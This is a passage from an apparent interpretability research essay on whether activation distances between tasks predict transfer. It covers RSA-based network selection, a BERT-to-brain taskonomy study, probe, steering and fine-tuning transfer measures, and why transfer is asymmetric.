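RSA correctly separated the four useful starting points from the two poor ones. The top four are within half a percentage point of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. Dwivedi and Roig nevertheless find it surprising that the network for semantic segmentation, the same kind of task, was not the best. The two poor networks did worse than random weights. A similarity score can rank networks, but it has no built-in threshold below which a starting point becomes harmful.

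The experiment supports the claim that distances track relatedness, using a measure of relatedness that doesn't come from the activations. However, it compares separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that distances between two tasks' inputs inside one network would predict transfer equally well.

### From vision to language

Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language in *Neural Language Taskonomy*, using brain activity as the reference. They took ten versions of BERT, an early language model, each fine-tuned for a different task, such as summarisation or finding names in a text. They used each version's final layer to predict the brain scans of people reading sentences or listening to a story, then grouped the tasks by how similar the predictions were.

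The versions that best predicted brain activity during reading included those trained to find names and to work out which expressions refer to the same thing. For listening, the best were trained on paraphrase, summarisation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study is part of the history of task maps, but its predictions transfer from a language model to a brain. Models trained on two different tasks can predict similar brain activity even if training on one task doesn't improve performance on the other.

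A direct test on a current language model would compare the distances between tasks in the original model with how much fine-tuning on one task changes performance on the others. The researcher would fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task and measure its performance on all the other tasks before and after. The similarity of the prompts' wording would be a necessary baseline, since it could predict both the distances and the changes in performance.

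Given the gradient formula, activation distance should be only partly successful in such a test. If two tasks have similar activations, a weight change made for one will also affect the other, but the backward signals determine whether it helps or hurts. Suppose one task is to give a word's synonym and the other its antonym, and their activations at some layer are nearly the same. Training that layer to output synonyms could then damage performance on antonyms. Activation distance would correctly predict a strong effect, but not whether it was transfer or interference.

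### Probe, steering and fine-tuning transfer

*A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* proposes several ways to measure transfer. These measures test different things, so a mismatch between one of them and the clustering can help explain what the clusters mean.

Probe transfer tests whether a network represents some property in the same way across two tasks. The researcher trains a linear classifier on activations from task $A$ and tests it on activations from task $B$. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish true from false sentences in English might be tested on sentences in Spanish. Its accuracy on Spanish is informative only when compared with that of a classifier trained on Spanish, which shows how well a linear classifier can separate true from false using the Spanish activations.

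Steering transfer asks whether a change that affects behaviour on one task has the same effect on another. The researcher finds a vector $v_A$ that changes some behaviour on task $A$, adds it to the activations on task $B$, and measures

$$\Delta_B(v_A)=\mathbb E_{x\in B}\bigl[m(h(x)+v_A)-m(h(x))\bigr]$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour. Kaarel and co-authors give the example of a disposition to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which one could try to transfer to another situation. A random vector of the same length is an essential control, because a large enough push in any direction can change the output. Function vectors would suit a version of this test, with a vector from one task added while the model does a related one.

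Fine-tuning transfer concerns learning. One copy of the model trains on $A$ and then briefly on $B$, and a second copy trains on $B$ for the same total number of steps. The measure is the difference in their final performance on $B$:

$$T(A\to B)=\mathrm{perf}_B(A\text{, then briefly }B)-\mathrm{perf}_B(B\text{ throughout})$$

A value near zero means that training on $A$ was almost as useful as training on $B$. The brief training at the end gives the model a chance to connect what it has learned to the new task. I would add a third copy that gets only the brief training on $B$, since without it we can't tell a small benefit from harm. A version that needs less compute puts examples of $A$ in the prompt instead of training the model.

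| Test | Tasks are far apart but transfer succeeds | Tasks are close but transfer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The property has the same code in both tasks, and the gap between them comes from something else, such as format | The tasks have different codes for the property, or the probe learned a shortcut that works only for $A$ |
| Steering | Later layers respond to the vector in the same way in both tasks | Later layers use similar activations differently, or the vector is too weak |
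| Fine-tuning | Training changed something that both tasks use, possibly at a layer the clustering didn't examine | The tasks share a topic or format but not a skill, they need conflicting outputs, or the model had little left to learn |

The first kind of disagreement can arise in the network with the stretched format axis. Its activations cluster by format, but a probe trained to separate direct translations from direct sums can rely on the task axis alone. If it does, it will also classify every multiple-choice prompt correctly by task.

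Successful probe transfer doesn't show that the network uses the property the probe detects. Steering is stronger evidence that it does, although a vector can have the same effect on two tasks through different later steps. Fine-tuning transfer is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it measures the effects of the new training as well as the structure that existed before it. None of the three can replace a circuit test as evidence of shared computation.

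### Why transfer can be one-way

Any distance between tasks is the same in both directions, but the help that one task gives another need not be. Suppose solving a word problem takes three skills: reading the problem, choosing an operation and adding. Training on word problems would then practise everything that plain addition needs. Training on addition would practise only one of the three skills that word problems need. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of skills, the share of task $B$ that training on $A$ covers is

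$$\mathrm{coverage}(A\to B)=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_B|}$$

This gives a value of 1 from word problems to addition and 1/3 in the other direction. A symmetric measure, such as the overlap between the two sets, gives 1/3 in both directions.

The circuits for entity binding show a similar imbalance. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first, higher than the first box's own circuit (0.80). The first box's circuit scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit.

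Transfer can also be unequal without one task containing the other. For a very small training step of size $\eta$ on task $A$, the loss on task $B$ becomes

$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)\approx L_B(\theta)-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$$

The change is the same if the tasks swap places, because $g_A\cdot g_B=g_B\cdot g_A$. But we usually want to compare training on $A$ with training on $B$ itself, which would lower $B$'s loss by $\eta\lVert g_B\rVert^2$. Suppose $g_A$ has length 3, $g_B$ has length 1, and their dot product is 1. A step on $A$ then lowers $B$'s loss as much as a step on $B$ would, while a step on $B$ lowers $A$'s loss only a ninth as much as a step on $A$ would. The cosine similarity is 1/3 in both directions.

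Dwivedi and Roig point out that RSA is symmetric and measured transfer is not, but argue that this doesn't matter for ranking starting networks. That is true for any one target task, because the ranking uses only the scores for that target. It can fail for several targets at once. Suppose that $A$ is a better starting point than $C$ for learning $B$, that $B$ is better than $A$ for learning $C$, and that $C$ is better than $B$ for learning $A$. With a symmetric score $s$, this would require

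$$s(A,B)>s(B,C)>s(A,C)>s(A,B)$$

which is impossible. At least one of the three rankings has to be wrong.

A comparison between distances and transfer should therefore divide the transfer table into two parts. If $T_{AB}$ is the transfer from $A$ to $B$, then

$$T_{AB}=\frac{T_{AB}+T_{BA}}{2}+\frac{T_{AB}-T_{BA}}{2}$$

The first part is the average of the two directions, and researchers can score distances against it. The second part changes sign when the tasks swap places, so no distance can predict it. If the second part is large, a better distance won't help, and the researcher needs a directed measure, such as testing each task's circuit on the other.
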